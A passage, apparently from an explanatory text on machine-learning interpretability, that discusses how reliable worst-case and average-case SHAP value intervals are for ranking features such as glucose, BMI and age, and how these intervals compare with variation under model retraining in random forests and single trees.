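| Age | 0.059 | 0.053–0.073 | 0.057–0.060 |

The worst-case intervals for glucose and BMI overlap, but both lie well above the interval for age. A cautious report would put glucose and BMI together in a first tier, with age below them. The average-case intervals don't overlap, so they support the full order. Whether to group the features depends on how cautious the user wants to be.

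Overlapping intervals don't prove that two features could swap ranks, because the lowest score for glucose and the highest for BMI may require the extra cases to fall in different leaves. An interval for the difference between the two scores would show whether they could. Zhu and colleagues show that the same method can compute this interval for a single tree, but they leave a full study to later work.

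The intervals are also a limited guide to how much SHAP values change with retraining. Zhu and colleagues retrained each model 100 times on resampled data and recorded the range of each feature's SHAP values. In random forests, features with wider intervals generally varied more, with Spearman correlations of 0.80 to 0.92, but in single trees the correlations were only 0.36 to 0.57. A high correlation means the intervals identify which scores are more fragile, but they may still be too narrow to contain the retrained values. The method holds the splits fixed, while retraining can change them, so a tier that stays intact when two cases are added may still break up when the lender trains its next model.
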